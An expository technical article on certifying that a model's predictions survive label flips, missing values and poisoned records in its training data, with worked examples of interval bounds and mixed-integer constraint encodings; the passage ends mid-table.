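# Certifying trained models against discrete and structured changes to their training data

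## What a training-data certificate promises

A training-data certificate is a mathematical proof that a stated property of a trained machine-learning model, usually one prediction, would hold if the model had been trained on any of many possible datasets. The training data may contain honest errors, such as a mistyped label or a skipped survey question, or an attacker may have planted errors, which security researchers call data poisoning. The proof works the same way in both cases because it depends on what the data could have been, not on who changed them.

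The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *National Poll on Healthy Aging (NPHA)* (2023) contains the answers of 714 older Americans on 14 categorical features, which are used to predict how many doctors a respondent sees in a year. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, trained a classifier on these records and asked what would happen if some respondents had rated their mental health one grade better than it really was. Nobody can find out which respondents did so, but a certificate for a given test person guarantees that the classifier's prediction for that person would be the same whichever respondents did.

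### The definition

Write D for the dataset as recorded, a list of records each with features and a label. The threat model is the set of rules that says which other datasets are possible: at most ten labels wrong, say, or any valid answer in place of a missing one. Write T(D) for the set of all datasets D′ that obey the rules. The training procedure A turns a dataset into parameters θ, the numbers inside the model, and f(x; θ) is the class that the model with those parameters assigns to an input x. A certificate for the input x and the class y is a proof that

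f(x; A(D′)) = y for every D′ in T(D).

This makes sense only if A gives one result for each dataset. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the usual assumptions that the initial parameters, the order in which training uses the records, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) are fixed.

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, take y to be the prediction of the model trained on D, so a certificate establishes that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Lorenz and colleagues take y to be the true label, so a certificate establishes both. When the output is a number, the prediction must stay within a stated distance of y instead of matching it exactly. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, give the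 example of a model that proposes a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If the pay records may understate each woman's fair salary by up to $10,000, the proposal could be anywhere from $68,000 to $83,000.

A certificate's usefulness depends on the choice of T(D), the set of datasets it covers. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* that if the true, fully corrected dataset is in T(D), cleaning the data cannot change a certified prediction, so money spent on cleaning for the sake of that prediction is wasted. If the true dataset is outside T(D), for example because some respondents overstated their health by two grades and the rules allowed for only one, the certificate is still a valid proof, but it doesn't show whether correcting the data would change the prediction. The data do not settle which rules are right. Meyer and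 colleagues point out that the same wage gap can be described as women being underpaid or men being overpaid, and the two descriptions yield different sets of datasets.

### How this differs from test-time robustness

Most proofs about neural networks concern a trained model, whose parameters are fixed while only the input varies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a yearly competition in which a typical problem consists of a trained digit classifier, an image, a limit on how far the image may change, and a time limit. The verifier must prove that no permitted change to the image changes the predicted class, or find one that does.

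A training-data certificate fixes the test input and lets the parameters vary with the training data, whereas a test-time certificate fixes the parameters and lets the input vary. Neither guarantee implies the other. A classifier's prediction may survive any small change to an image and still depend on three mislabelled training records. Sosnin and colleagues explain that the tools for test-time certification do not carry over directly, because the analysis has to follow every update of the training run rather than one pass through a finished network. The weights, which are constants in test-time certification, become unknowns, so multiplying a weight by an input gives a product of two unknowns. A constraint that contains such a product is called bilinear.

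### One step of training

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, starts from some initial parameters and improves them in small steps. Each step takes a batch of records, measures with a loss function how badly the current model does on them, and computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. It then moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

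new θ = old θ − α × (average gradient over the batch),

where α is the learning rate.

Two functions recur in the methods that follow. A network consists of layers of weighted sums, usually with the ReLU (rectified linear unit) between them. The ReLU, defined as ReLU(u) = max(0, u), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The hinge loss compares a score s with a label y, written as +1 or −1, and equals max(0, 1 − ys). It is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1. Otherwise it is linear in s with slope −y. Each function consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink, so a single 0-or-1 variable can record which piece applies. Lorenz and colleagues therefore train with the hinge loss, which they can encode exactly, whereas they would have to approximate other losses.

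Suppose a model with no ReLU has weights (0.3, 0.2) and computes its score as the weighted sum of two features. It takes one training step, with learning rate 0.1, on a single record with features (1, 1), whose score is 0.5. If the record's label is +1, the hinge loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, −1), so the new weights are (0.4, 0.3). If the label is flipped to −1, the loss is 1.5 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the new weights are (0.2, 0.1). If the threat model allows only this flip, T(D) contains two datasets and training can produce exactly two models. For a test input (1, −1), the first model computes 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the second computes 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Both scores are positive, so both models predict +1, and checking these two cases certifies the prediction.

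### Why trying every dataset fails

Real data has too many possible versions to train a model on each one. Drews and colleagues start from a toy dataset of 13 records, of which an attacker may have contributed up to two. Removing none, one or two records leaves 92 possible datasets, few enough to train on each. With 1,000 records and up to ten removals, there are about 10²³. In the health survey, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose which seven of the 714 records to alter, not counting the different values the altered records could take. With missing values, if each of N records has M possible versions, there are Mᴺ possible datasets.

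A certificate can sometimes be checked efficiently even when the number of possible training sets is large. Karlaš and colleagues do this for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts by a vote among the training records most similar to the test input. Their check takes time polynomial in N and M because each record enters the vote through its own similarity to the test input. In gradient descent, the records' effects are not separate. A changed record alters the gradient in its batch, which changes the parameters and so the gradients of all later records. By the end, every parameter depends on every record. Two altered labels may therefore cancel out or reinforce each other in a way that can't be seen by changing either one alone.

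Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that certifying a fixed ReLU network at test time is already coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on all instances. They also place a second problem, finding parameters that make a network robust to changes in its input, in a class believed to be harder still. Lorenz and colleagues cite this second result for training-data certificates, but certifying against changes to training data is a different problem. A single bad dataset refutes a training-data certificate, and one training run is enough to show that the dataset is bad.

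### Parameter bounds

Certification methods usually avoid enumerating datasets by bounding the model's parameters instead. Parameter bounds contain every parameter value that training on a dataset in T(D) could produce. In the simplest form, each parameter has its own lower and upper limit, so the bounds form a box. If the model predicts y for all parameters within the bounds, it predicts y after training on any dataset in T(D), so the prediction is certified. Sosnin and colleagues state the same result for any measure of harm J, whose largest value over all the datasets is at most its largest value over all parameters within the bounds. The same bounds work for any number of test inputs, so the most computationally demanding step is done only once.

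The converse can fail. In the two-weight example, the reachable weights are (0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1), so the tightest box lets the first weight range from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. That box also contains (0.2, 0.3), which no permitted dataset produces and which gives the test input (1, −1) a score of −0.1. The prediction therefore changes inside the box, and the certifier cannot issue a certificate even though no permitted dataset changes the prediction. This happens because the box limits each weight separately and so loses the fact that they rise and fall together. Certifiers that use such intervals throughout are fast, and the next section discusses when they are good enough.

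A certifier is sound if it never certifies something false. It is exact, or complete, if it also certifies everything that is true under the threat model. The box argument is sound but not exact. Soundness is indispensable, since a proof that may be wrong is only an estimate, but exactness can be given up to reduce computation. If an exact certifier fails to certify a prediction, some permitted dataset changes that prediction. Failure is ambiguous when the certifier is only sound, because such a dataset may exist or the bounds may have been too loose.

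### Mixed-integer programs

A more exact analysis has to keep the links that a box discards and treat each discrete change as either made or not made, as with a flipped label. Mixed-integer programs can do both. A mixed-integer program maximizes or minimizes a quantity, called the objective, subject to constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 and 1 can represent whether a statement is true, such as "record 17 has the wrong label" or "this ReLU is on its flat piece".

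Solvers attack such problems by branch and bound. SMU's *Branch-and-Bound Example 2* works through the problem of maximising 5x₁ + 8x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and 5x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 45, where x₁ and x₂ are non-negative whole numbers. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which gives an easier problem called a relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution the original allowed and more, so no whole-number solution can beat its best value, 41.25 at (2.25, 3.75). Rounding that point does not solve the original problem, because the nearest whole-number point, (2, 4), breaks the second constraint and rounding down to (2, 3) gives only 34. The solver therefore branches into two smaller problems, one with x₁ at most 2 and the other with x₁ at least 3, each with its own relaxation.

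| Case | Best value of the relaxation | What follows | Incumbent | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 41.25 at (2.25, 3.75) | Branch on x₁ | none | 41.25 |
| x₁ ≤ 2 | 41.11 at (2, 3.89) | Branch on x₂ later | none | 41.25 |
| x₁ ≥ 3 | 39 at (3, 3) | Whole numbers: keep the solution, close the case | 39 | 41.11 |
| x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≤ 3 | 34 at (2, 3) | Worse than 39: close | 39 | 41.11 |
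| x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≥ 4 | 41 at (1.8, 4) | Branch on x₁ | 39 | 41 |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 4 | 40.56 at (1, 4.44) | Branch on x₂ later | 39 | 41 |
| x₁ = 2, x₂ ≥ 4 | no solution | Close | 39 | 40.56 |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ = 4 | 37 at (1, 4) | Worse than 39: close | 39 | 40.56 |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 5 | 40 at (0, 5) | Better than 39: keep, close | 40 | 40 |

The incumbent is the best whole-number solution found so far. The dual bound is a proven limit on what any solution could achieve, and the solver computes it as the best value among the incumbent and the relaxations of the cases still open. According to Gurobi's *MIP Logging*, which covers the commercial solver that Lorenz and colleagues use, the optimum always lies between the incumbent's value and the dual bound. Here the two meet at 40, so the search is over. In larger problems they may never meet in the time available, because the number of cases can double with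 each additional variable, but the dual bound is valid throughout the search. In this example, the first line of the table was already enough to rule out an objective of 42.

A certifier has to show only that the worst permitted dataset would not change the prediction, and it can do so without finding that dataset. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the permitted changes, every training step and the final evaluation as the constraints of one program. Solving it gives the smallest margin by which the class y wins at the test input. For the two-weight model, a program with one 0/1 variable for the doubtful label gives a smallest margin of 0.1, which certifies the prediction, which the box failed to do.

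Because this is a minimisation, the dual bound is a lower limit on the margin. Once it rises above zero, the prediction is certified and the solver can stop. If the solver finds an incumbent with a negative margin, it has found a dataset in T(D) on which training gives a different answer, which anyone can confirm by training on it. If time runs out while the dual bound is below zero and the incumbent's margin is above zero, the result is undecided. A negative incumbent is sure to correspond to a real dataset only if the program describes training exactly. If some of the constraints are relaxations, as in any method that passes parameter bounds from one training step to the next, a positive dual bound still certifies the prediction, but a negative incumbent may not correspond to any dataset.

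## Deciding whether interval bounds are enough

The certifiers that need the least computation keep a lower and an upper bound for every number in the training run. They take little more computation than ordinary training, so they are worth trying first. Whether they are enough depends on how much the bounds include beyond what the threat model allows, and on how much they widen during training.

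### How an interval certifier works

Certifiers of this kind appeared in 2024 in work by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, and by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. Both replace each number in the training run with an interval and each operation with a version that works on intervals:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
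- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

For a non-decreasing function such as the ReLU, evaluating the interval's two endpoints is enough to bound the output. Each rule returns an interval that contains every possible result, so a chain of any length is sound.

The certifier first puts a box around the data. It passes the box forward through the network to bound the activations and the score, then backward to bound each gradient. It then subtracts the gradient interval from the parameter interval, and the next training step starts from the resulting parameter box. After the last step, one more pass bounds the score of a test input.

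The two-weight model from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Its weights start at (0.3, 0.2), and it takes one step with learning rate 0.1 on a record with features (1, 1) and label +1. The table compares a threat model in which each feature may be off by up to 0.1 with one in which the label may be wrong.

| Quantity | Noisy features | Doubtful label |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature | [0.9, 1.1] | 1 |
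| Label | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| Score | [0.45, 0.55] | 0.5 |
| Hinge loss | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| Gradient for each weight | [−1.1, −0.9] | [−1, 1] |
| New first weight | [0.39, 0.41] | [0.2, 0.4] |
| New second weight | [0.29, 0.31] | [0.1, 0.3] |
| Score of test input (1, −1) | [0.08, 0.12] | [−0.1, 0.3] |

The test score stays positive under the noisy features, so the certifier proves the prediction. It fails with the doubtful label because, as in the previous section, the box lets the two weights vary separately. This looseness comes from the arithmetic of training, not from the label being discrete. A fractional label y between −1 and 1 would give weights 0.3 + 0.1y and 0.2 + 0.1y, and a test score of 0.1 whatever y is. In other cases the looseness comes from the box around the data, which needs a different remedy.

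The width of the intervals also matters. The label interval in the table is ten times as wide as the feature intervals. For a small network trained on two-dimensional data, Sosnin and colleagues found that allowing five label flips per batch gave bounds about as wide as allowing small feature changes in 200 records. When labels are continuous and the changes are of equal size, feature changes widen the bounds more than label changes do, because a changed feature affects both the forward and backward passes, while a changed label affects only the backward pass.

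Interval matrix operations require at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones. Sosnin and colleagues report that a training step with interval bounds took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12 on household electricity data and 53 seconds instead of 42 on a steering model for a self-driving car. They describe the overhead as typically less than a factor of two, though on retinal scans a step took 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10.

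In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues allowed a small change to every feature of every training record and of the test input. Starting from models at 50% accuracy, they reached a certified accuracy of 75% on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, with changes of up to 0.001, and 60% on handwritten ones and sevens, with changes of up to 0.0001. They name over-approximation as the method's main limitation. It arises partly because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the parameter box widens at every update. They also compared FullCert with BagFlip, an earlier certifier that trains 1,000 models and covers flips to a small share of features or labels. Each method did well on the kind of change it was built for and poorly on the other.

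### Which threat models are boxes

Interval bounds can cover any bounded change to the training data, including changes to categorical features. Every such change fits inside some box, and a certificate for the box is also valid for the smaller set of datasets inside it. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz et al.) includes a table that marks interval methods as unable to handle categorical features or "complex perturbations". This is correct only in the sense that intervals cannot represent these changes without adding datasets that could never occur.

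A threat model is exactly a box if it passes two tests:

1. Each number may take every value between its own lowest and highest.
2. Any combination of values that are permitted one at a time is permitted together.

Discrete values fail the first test, and any rule that links one number to another fails the second.

| Rule | Exactly a box? | What the smallest box adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature may be off by up to ε | Yes | Nothing |
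| A salary may be understated by up to $10,000 | Yes | Nothing |
| Features may change, except in records of one recorded class | Yes | Nothing |
| A missing grade from 1 to 5, coded as one number | Almost | Grades such as 2.5 |
| A missing answer, coded one-hot | No | Respondents with several answers or none |
| All salaries are understated by the same unknown amount | No | A different amount for each record |
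| A feature may change only if the label changed | No | Changed features with the label intact |
| At most n records may change | No | Datasets in which every record changed |

A box is enough to express changes in one direction only and changes that depend on a record's class (the second and third rows), although Lorenz and colleagues list both among the things their constraints can express beyond standard noise. If a value can only have been understated, its interval starts at the recorded value and extends upwards. FullCert's experiments use the same margin on both sides, but the arithmetic accepts any pair of limits. A one-sided change does need a largest possible value, but so does a mixed-integer program that uses big-M constraints.

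The class rule defines a box because the recorded label is known before training. The certifier can give each record of the protected class an interval of zero width and leave the other records' intervals unchanged. If the label may also be wrong, and the rule refers to the true label, the permitted feature changes depend on an unknown and the second test fails.

Restrictions on label flips can narrow the box in the same way. Sosnin and colleagues note that if labels can flip only to or from certain classes, the label entries for the other classes can stay fixed, which gives stronger bounds.

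### What the box costs for categorical answers

Suppose a survey question has five possible answers, encoded as five one-hot entries to which the model gives the weights (5, 4, 3, 2, 1). Each respondent's answer contributes exactly one of these weights to the score. If the answer is missing and could be any of the five, the contribution lies in [1, 5].

An interval certifier gives each of the five entries the interval [0, 1]. The contribution can then range from 0, for a respondent who chose nothing, to 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, for one who chose everything. This range is almost four times as wide as the true one.

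The box drops two constraints here, that each entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries sum to 1. Only dropping the second loosens the bound in this example. If the entries could be fractions but still had to sum to 1, the contribution would be a weighted average of the five weights and would stay between 1 and 5. A good first step towards a tighter bound in such cases is to restore the sum, which takes one linear constraint and no integer variables.

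Restricting inputs to whole numbers can tighten the bounds when the model is nonlinear between the permitted values. Let x be a yes-or-no answer, coded 1 or 0, and let a network compute ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x). The output is 1 for both answers but 0 at x = 0.5, so any valid bounds over the whole interval [0, 1] must include an output that neither answer produces. Interval arithmetic gives the even looser range [0, 2], because it adds the maximum values of the two ReLUs even though no single x attains both.

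The missing answer affects training as well as the score. The gradient for each category's weight is its entry times the gradient for the score, so only the chosen category's weight actually changes, but under the box all five can change at once.

Interval bounds are much tighter for ordered answers if they are coded as a single number instead of one-hot. Let g be a grade from 1 to 5 that contributes 6 − g to the score, which reproduces the same five contributions. A missing grade has the interval [1, 5], and its contribution is also [1, 5], which is exactly the true range. Lorenz and colleagues used a rule for optimistic answers under which a reported grade is either right or one step too high. For a reported 4, the true contribution is therefore 2 or 3. The single-number code gives [2, 3], while the one-hot code lets both entries vary between 0 and 1 and gives [0, 5]. This is not a reason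 to recode a dataset just to make certification easier, because a single number with one weight forces equal steps between neighbouring grades. Recoding therefore produces a different model, and the certificate would apply to that model.

Class labels have the same problem when there are more than two classes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the scores is p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label. Both sum to one, so the entries of the gradient sum to zero. Sosnin and colleagues bound each entry separately, between pᵢ − 1 and pᵢ when p is known. With three equally likely classes, their box contains the gradient (−2/3, −2/3, −2/3), which would raise all three scores at once. No label produces such a gradient. They report weaker guarantees for problems with several classes than for two-class problems or regression, and attribute this to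 the loose intervals for losses such as cross-entropy.

### Changes that depend on other changes

Suppose a clerk sometimes copied a patient's outcome from the wrong line, and the measurement next to it may be wrong too, but only when the outcome is wrong. One record has the measurement 2 and the outcome label +1. If the label should be −1, the true measurement may be anything from 2 to 5.

For a model with a single weight of 0.1 and the hinge loss, the loss is positive in every case, so the gradient is minus the label times the measurement. The gradient is −2 if the record is right and somewhere in [2, 5] if it is wrong. The smallest box that covers both cases allows any measurement in [2, 5] with any label in [−1, 1], so its gradient interval is [−5, 5]. A gradient of −5 requires a correct label with a measurement of 5, which the rule excludes.

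This loss is easy to avoid when few records are in doubt. The threat model consists of two boxes, one in which the record is right and one in which both entries may differ, so running the interval certifier once on each covers every permitted dataset and no others. A missing one-hot answer splits into five cases in the same way. The number of runs multiplies with each doubtful record, so ten records with two cases each need 1,024 runs.

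### How interval methods handle a budget

Interval bounds can't express a limit on the number of changed records, because they bound each record separately. Suppose at most one of 1,000 labels is wrong, but it could be any of them. Each label then needs its own interval, and the resulting box includes the dataset in which all 1,000 are wrong. Sosnin and colleagues partly restore the limit at the step where training averages the gradients of a batch.

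Let the batch contain b records, of which up to n may change. For one parameter, let Uᵢ be the upper limit on the gradient of record i as recorded, given the current parameter box. Let Vᵢ be the upper limit if record i may also be altered. *Abstract Gradient Training* by Sosnin and colleagues gives a rule for each of three kinds of change:

| Permitted change | Upper limit on the average gradient |
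|---|---|
| Alter up to n records within set limits | (sum of all Uᵢ + sum of the n largest Vᵢ − Uᵢ) / b |
| Remove up to n records | (sum of the b − n largest Uᵢ) / (b − n) |
| Replace up to n records with arbitrary ones | (sum of the b − n largest Uᵢ + nκ) / b |

The first rule, which covers label flips and small feature changes, starts from the unaltered batch and adds the n changes that could raise the gradient most. The second rule drops the n records with the smallest gradients, which raises the average most. The lower limits follow by the same reasoning, using the changes and removals that lower the gradient most.

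The third rule applies only to models trained with gradient clipping. An arbitrary record can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so without clipping there is no finite bound. If training clips every entry of each record's gradient to lie between −κ and κ, n new records can add at most nκ to each entry of the sum. Sosnin and colleagues compared the rules on 3,000 synthetic records and got the tightest bounds for removal, where every gradient in the sum comes from a record in the training data.

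All three rules are sound, but the certifier applies them to each parameter separately, and the worst records for one parameter are rarely the worst for another. For example, suppose there are four records, all labeled +1, with features (3, 0.5), (0.5, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 1). The model starts with both weights at zero, uses the hinge loss, and takes one full-batch gradient step with learning rate 0.1. At most one label may be flipped, and the test input is (1, 1).

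| Case | Sum of the gradients | New weights | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | (−5.5, −5.5) | (0.1375, 0.1375) | 0.275 |
| Flip record 1 | (0.5, −4.5) | (−0.0125, 0.1125) | 0.1 |
| Flip record 2 | (−4.5, 0.5) | (0.1125, −0.0125) | 0.1 |
| Flip record 3 or 4 | (−3.5, −3.5) | (0.0875, 0.0875) | 0.175 |
| Worst case under the budget rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.0125, −0.0125) | −0.025 |
| Worst case in a box without a budget | (5.5, 5.5) | (−0.1375, −0.1375) | −0.275 |

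No single flip brings the score below 0.1, so the prediction is safe. The budget rule gives a much tighter bound than the plain box but still narrowly fails to certify the prediction, because it combines the worst first weight, which requires flipping record 1, with the worst second weight, which requires flipping record 2, even though only one flip is allowed.

Sosnin and colleagues also apply the budget to each batch separately, so up to n records may change in every batch. The resulting certificate covers n changes in the whole dataset, even if they all fall in one batch. But in a run of 14 batches with n = 1, the bounds also allow for 14 separate changes. Putting the whole dataset in one batch doesn't fully fix this, because if training makes several passes over the data, the bounds still allow for a different record to change in each pass.

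These weaknesses shrink when n is small compared with the batch and training is short. Interval bounds can then be useful even for label flips. Sosnin and colleagues took a network trained to tell healthy from diseased retinas and retrained only its last layer, for two passes over the data, to include a disease it had not seen. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 of the new disease, and about 600 of those could be mislabeled before the certified accuracy fell to that of the original network. They say useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes than is typical, so anyone who plans to certify a model should choose these settings before training.

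### When retraining on every dataset is enough

When there are few permitted datasets, the simplest exact method is to train on all of them. If at most one of 128 labels is wrong, that takes 128 retrainings besides the original run. Sosnin and colleagues did this to check their bounds for a ten-parameter classifier. Interval bounds took 2.2 seconds to compute, and their widths totalled 339.7 across the ten parameters. Another exact method gave a total of 15.3, and the retrained models confirmed that each of its limits is reached by flipping some label. The interval bounds were therefore about 22 times too wide.

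The count grows quickly with the budget. For 100 labels it is:

| Greatest number of flips | Possible datasets | Time at 1,000 retrainings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 68 minutes |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 22 hours |

The speed in the last column is only an illustration, but many small models can be trained at once on a graphics processor. Sosnin and colleagues use such a search inside their exact certifier, on a dataset of 100 records, and say it can try every case up to about four flips. With five options for each missing answer, three missing answers give 125 possible datasets and ten give 9,765,625.

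Retraining works with any loss function and training algorithm, as long as the initial parameters and the order of the records stay fixed. It also covers test inputs that arrive later, if someone keeps the trained models. It cannot cover a feature that may take any value in a range, because there are infinitely many datasets to try.

Interval bounds do worst on small datasets, where retraining is also most practical, because each record makes up a larger share of its batch. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) report that earlier bounding methods gave only trivial guarantees on the three small datasets in their experiments, the largest of which had 320 training records. For classification, a trivial guarantee means a certified accuracy of 0%.

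### A decision procedure

1. Count the permitted datasets. If there are few enough to train on each, do that, and the answer is exact.
2. Otherwise, run an interval certifier on the smallest box that contains the threat model, and use the matching budget rule if there is a budget. Every prediction it certifies is settled, even if the threat model is not a box.
3. For the remaining predictions, apply the two tests for a box. If the threat model passes both, more detailed rules about the data cannot help, because the looseness comes from the arithmetic of training. The remedy is a tighter analysis of the training steps.
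4. If the threat model fails a test but splits into a handful of boxes, run the interval certifier on each one. A prediction is certified if it holds in all of them.
5. If it would split into too many boxes, write the rules as constraints and give them to a solver.

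## Writing discrete and structured changes as constraints

A solver takes a threat model as a list of equations and inequalities, in which the recorded values are constants and the possible true values are unknowns. Each choice of values for the unknowns that satisfies the whole list is one dataset in T(D). Below, xᵢ and yᵢ are the recorded features and label of record i, and x′ᵢ and y′ᵢ are their possible true values. Labels are +1 or −1 unless stated otherwise.

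### Altered records and a budget

Sosnin and colleagues give each record a marker sᵢ, which is 1 if the record may differ from what was recorded and 0 if it may not. A budget of n records is then one inequality:

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ n

The markers have no effect until other constraints use them. For a numerical feature that may be off by up to ε, the constraint is

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ.

With ε = 0.3, a measurement recorded as 2.0 stays at 2.0 if its marker is 0 and may take any value from 1.7 to 2.3, including 2.0, if its marker is 1. If the true value can only be higher than the recorded one, the left-hand side becomes xᵢ.

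A label flip needs only an equation:

y′ᵢ = (1 − 2sᵢ)yᵢ

A recorded +1 stays +1 when sᵢ = 0 and becomes −1 when sᵢ = 1. This forces every marked label to flip, which is wrong if the same marker also permits a feature change, because a record might have a wrong measurement and a correct label. Sosnin and colleagues therefore use a looser form, with labels coded 0 and 1:

yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ y′ᵢ ≤ yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ, with y′ᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

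A label may take either value if it is marked (sᵢ = 1) and otherwise keeps its recorded value. With more than two classes, the label becomes a one-hot row whose entries sum to 1, and the entry for the recorded class must be at least 1 − sᵢ.

### Categorical answers

For a missing answer coded one-hot, Lorenz and colleagues require

x′ⱼ = 0 or 1 for every category j, and x′₁ + x′₂ + … = 1.

With five categories, exactly five rows satisfy this. No marker is needed, because the blank itself shows which record is in doubt.

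If a respondent reported grade k and the true grade may be one step worse, the constraints are

x′ₖ + x′ₖ₋₁ = 1, with both entries 0 or 1 and all other entries 0.

A reported 4 can then only be a 4 or a 3. The lowest grade stays fixed because there is nothing below it. As written, the constraints allow any number of respondents to have overstated their health. We can limit the number by setting x′ₖ₋₁ = sᵢ and x′ₖ = 1 − sᵢ and putting a budget on the markers sᵢ.

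Some errors leave only a few possibilities for the true value. *Mixed integer optimization*, a chapter in the modelling guide from the solver company MOSEK, represents such a choice with one 0/1 variable per possible value, exactly one of which equals 1. Suppose a weight recorded as 154 kilograms may have been in pounds, which would make it about 70 kilograms. Then x′ = 154z₁ + 70z₂, with z₁ + z₂ = 1. An interval from 70 to 154 would also include weights that fit neither unit, such as 100 kilograms.

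A cap on the number of changed entries within a record needs a marker zⱼ for each entry. If entry j can move by at most Mⱼ, the constraints are

−Mⱼzⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ Mⱼzⱼ for every j, and z₁ + z₂ + … ≤ k.

With k = 2, any two of the ten laboratory values in a record may be wrong. Changing a one-hot answer changes two entries, because the old category goes from 1 to 0 and the new one from 0 to 1. A cap of one changed entry would therefore forbid every change of answer, so it is safer to use one marker per question.

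### If-then rules

One of the two basic forms of rule for linking changes is "if a then b". YALMIP's *Logics and integer-programming representations*, a page from the manual of an optimisation toolbox, writes this rule for two 0/1 variables as b ≥ a. For example, if a wrong label always means that the date is wrong too, the variable marking a wrong date must be at least as large as the one marking a wrong label.

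The second form switches an inequality on. "If a = 1, then f(x) ≤ 0" becomes

f(x) ≤ M(1 − a),

where M is at least as large as any value f(x) can take. When a = 1, the right-hand side is zero and the rule applies. When a = 0, the right-hand side is M and the constraint excludes nothing. This is a big-M constraint.

The clerk in the previous section, who may have miscopied a measurement only if the label was wrong too, needs one marker:

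2 ≤ x′ ≤ 2 + 3s, and y′ = 1 − 2s.

If the marker s is 0, the record is (2, +1). If s is 1, the label is −1 and the measurement lies between 2 and 5. These constraints rule out the gradient of −5 that the box wrongly allowed. Ten such records need ten markers, whereas splitting into boxes needed 1,024 interval runs. A solver may still have to explore many combinations of marker values.

A rule may also depend on a true label that is in doubt. If features are exact for everyone who truly belongs to class +1 and may be off by up to ε for everyone else, the permitted error is ε(1 − y′ᵢ)/2, where y′ᵢ is the true label, either +1 or −1.

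### Removing, replacing and adding records

Removal changes the training step itself, because the step averages over the records that remain. Sosnin and colleagues, in *Abstract Gradient Training*, use

new θ = old θ − α × (sum of (1 − sᵢ)gᵢ) / (b − sum of sᵢ),

where both sums run over a batch of b records and gᵢ is the gradient of record i. With gradients 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3. Removing the third record makes it (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, whereas dividing by the original batch size would wrongly give 1. Multiplying both sides by the divisor turns the fraction into products of unknowns. The budget should be smaller than the smallest batch, since otherwise the divisor can reach zero.

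This encoding keeps the other records in their original batches, so it doesn't describe retraining on a shortened file, where later records move up to fill the gaps.

For replacement, the new record must come from a bounded domain. If a feature can lie between L and U, the constraint is

xᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + Lsᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + Usᵢ.

If the domain for age is 18 to 100, an age recorded as 34 stays at 34 when unmarked and may take any value in the domain when marked. The drawback is that every record then has wide limits, even though at most n records change. Sosnin and colleagues also give a version that keeps the original records fixed and adds n substitutes with wide limits. A 0/1 variable for each pair of record and substitute determines whether the substitute replaces that record, so each substitute enters training only in the batches of the record it replaces.

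Adding records works like removal in reverse. Each possible extra record has a 0/1 variable for its presence, and the batch size grows by the number of extra records present. The threat model must specify which batch each one would join.

### Rules for the whole dataset

A cap on errors within one demographic group is a second budget over fewer markers. If at most ten labels are wrong overall and at most two of those belong to women, the constraints are

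sum of all sᵢ ≤ 10, and sum of sᵢ over women ≤ 2.

If a record's group may be wrong, membership is also unknown. Let mᵢ be 1 if person i is truly in the group and 0 otherwise. Another 0/1 variable, cᵢ, satisfies cᵢ ≥ sᵢ + mᵢ − 1, so it must be 1 whenever sᵢ and mᵢ are both 1. The cap then applies to the sum of the cᵢ.

Errors with a common cause share a variable. If all salaries are understated by the same unknown amount of up to $10,000, then x′ᵢ = xᵢ + d for every record, with a single d between 0 and 10,000. If three annotators labelled 100 records each and one of them may have been careless, each annotator gets a 0/1 variable. These variables must sum to at most 1, and each record's marker can be no larger than its annotator's variable. The constraints then allow up to 100 wrong labels, all from the same annotator. A plain budget of 100 would also allow errors spread across all three.

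Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, offered an earlier way to state and combine such rules. Their language has three components, named after what may have gone wrong in the recorded data:

| Component | Suspected problem | Permitted datasets | As constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISS, with limit m | People were left out | Up to m records added | Presence variables for m extra records |
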